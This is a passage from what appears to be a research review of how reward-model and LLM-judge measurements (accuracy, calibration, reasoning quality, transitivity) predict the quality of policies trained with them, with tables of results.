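The largest judge agreed most with GPT-4o but produced the weakest policy, possibly because almost all its rewards were near the maximum. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its decisions agreed with GPT-4o much less, at 0.609, yet its policy scored 0.594.

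Probabilities near 1 hide differences that log-odds preserve. A probability of 0.99 is only 0.04 above 0.95, but the log-odds differ by 1.65. Training with a Bradley–Terry reward model normally avoids this problem because it uses the scores themselves as rewards. GRPO normally rescales rewards within each group, which can also enlarge small differences, but if those differences are mostly noise, the policy will learn from noise.

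The comparison has several weaknesses. The judges used in training were fitted separately from those in the fixed test, each policy had only one training run, and the policy scores come from 100 prompts. The 95% intervals for the best and worst policies, 0.57–0.71 and 0.43–0.58, barely overlap, but the policies in between are hard to tell apart.

### Accuracy for the right reasons

For judges that write out their reasoning, the share of HelpSteer3 choices that were correct for sound reasons predicted policy quality much better than accuracy did, though the gap came largely from one failed policy. Lai and colleagues report the same pattern on RewardBench 2 (0.92 against 0.38 for accuracy) and Preference Proxy Evaluations (0.96 against 0.22). These results aren't independent confirmation, because they come from the same seven judges and policies.

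Their training experiment is more informative. They trained two copies of the same judge, rewarding one for every correct choice and the other only when its choice was correct and its reasons matched a reference explanation. They then trained a policy with each judge.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Correct for sound reasons | Policy's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before this training | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
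| Rewarded for correct choices | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Rewarded for correct choices with sound reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

The judge trained on reasons produced a policy that scored 2.3 points higher, although the judges' accuracies differed by less than a point. With a smaller judge, the difference in policy score was 2.1 points. However, training only on correct choices made the larger judge's reasons worse without making its policy worse, so the quality of a judge's reasons does not exactly predict the policy's score. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges' reasons against them, so the test may favour judges that reason like Gemini.

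### Why these experiments can't test transitivity

A gold reward model gives each response one number, so its preferences can't form a cycle. Wen and colleagues trained their reward models on real preference data, which may contain cycles, but the gold reward model had already reduced those preferences to one score per response. Any quality their policies lost relative to the gold model came from other causes, such as noisy labels. Experiments of this kind therefore can't show whether cycles in the training data lead to worse policies.

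Replacing the gold reward model with cyclic preferences would also require a new definition of failure. If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model should give all three responses in Condorcet's cycle the same score. Small errors will put one slightly ahead, and without a drift penalty a policy could learn to give that response every time. If the response is A, two thirds of people would prefer C. A policy that gave each response a third of the time would win half its comparisons against any other policy that chose among the three. A gold reward model that scored A, B and C equally would rate both policies the same and show no loss.

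None of the experiments described here measured both cycles and the quality of the trained policy. The comparisons of policies trained with general preference models come closest, but they did not establish how often the training preferences were cyclic. Researchers could test the effect of cycles by using a panel of reward functions that rank responses differently as the gold standard. They could vary how often the panel's majority preferences form cycles while keeping the amount of data and the level of disagreement fixed. After training a Bradley–Terry reward model and a policy on each version, they could measure the policy's lowest win rate against a fixed set of other policies, as judged by the panel.

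### The evidence for each measurement

The correlations below come from different tasks and policies, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Measurement | Evidence that it predicts the policy | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on response pairs | Rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (Wen and colleagues) | Ten reward models with flipped labels; gold reward model |
| Accuracy on response pairs | Below 0.4 and sometimes negative (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*) | 13 varied reward models, four policies; reinforcement learning |
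| Harm-aware accuracy | Usually better than standard accuracy, but still below 0.4 (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*) | Same |
| RewardBench 2 score | 0.87 for best-of-16; no useful prediction for PPO once reward models with flipped labels are excluded (Malik and colleagues) | 113 reward models for best-of-16, 17 for PPO |
| Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes | 0.77 with users' opinions of the policies (Frick and colleagues) | Nine reward models; DPO |
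| Held-out loss | Weak evidence that equal loss gives equal results (Gao and colleagues) | Best-of-1,000; gold labels without disagreement |
| ECE on a fixed test | 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO (Wen and colleagues) | Compared with gold rankings, not human votes |
| ECE on the policy's own answers | Half the error, but no clear difference between policies (Agnihotri and Kapoor) | Two judges, mathematics, one run each |
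| Score variance on the policy's responses | 0.83 with early gains in true quality (Razin and colleagues) | Six reward models, one of them artificial |
| Variation in reward within a group | The judge with nearly constant rewards trained the weakest policy (*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*) | Checklist rewards, one run per judge |
| Correct choices with sound reasons | 0.92 to 0.96, against 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy (Lai and colleagues) | Seven judges that write out their reasoning |
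| Transitivity, triangle inequality and Bradley–Terry fit | Not tested | Gold reward models cannot produce cycles |
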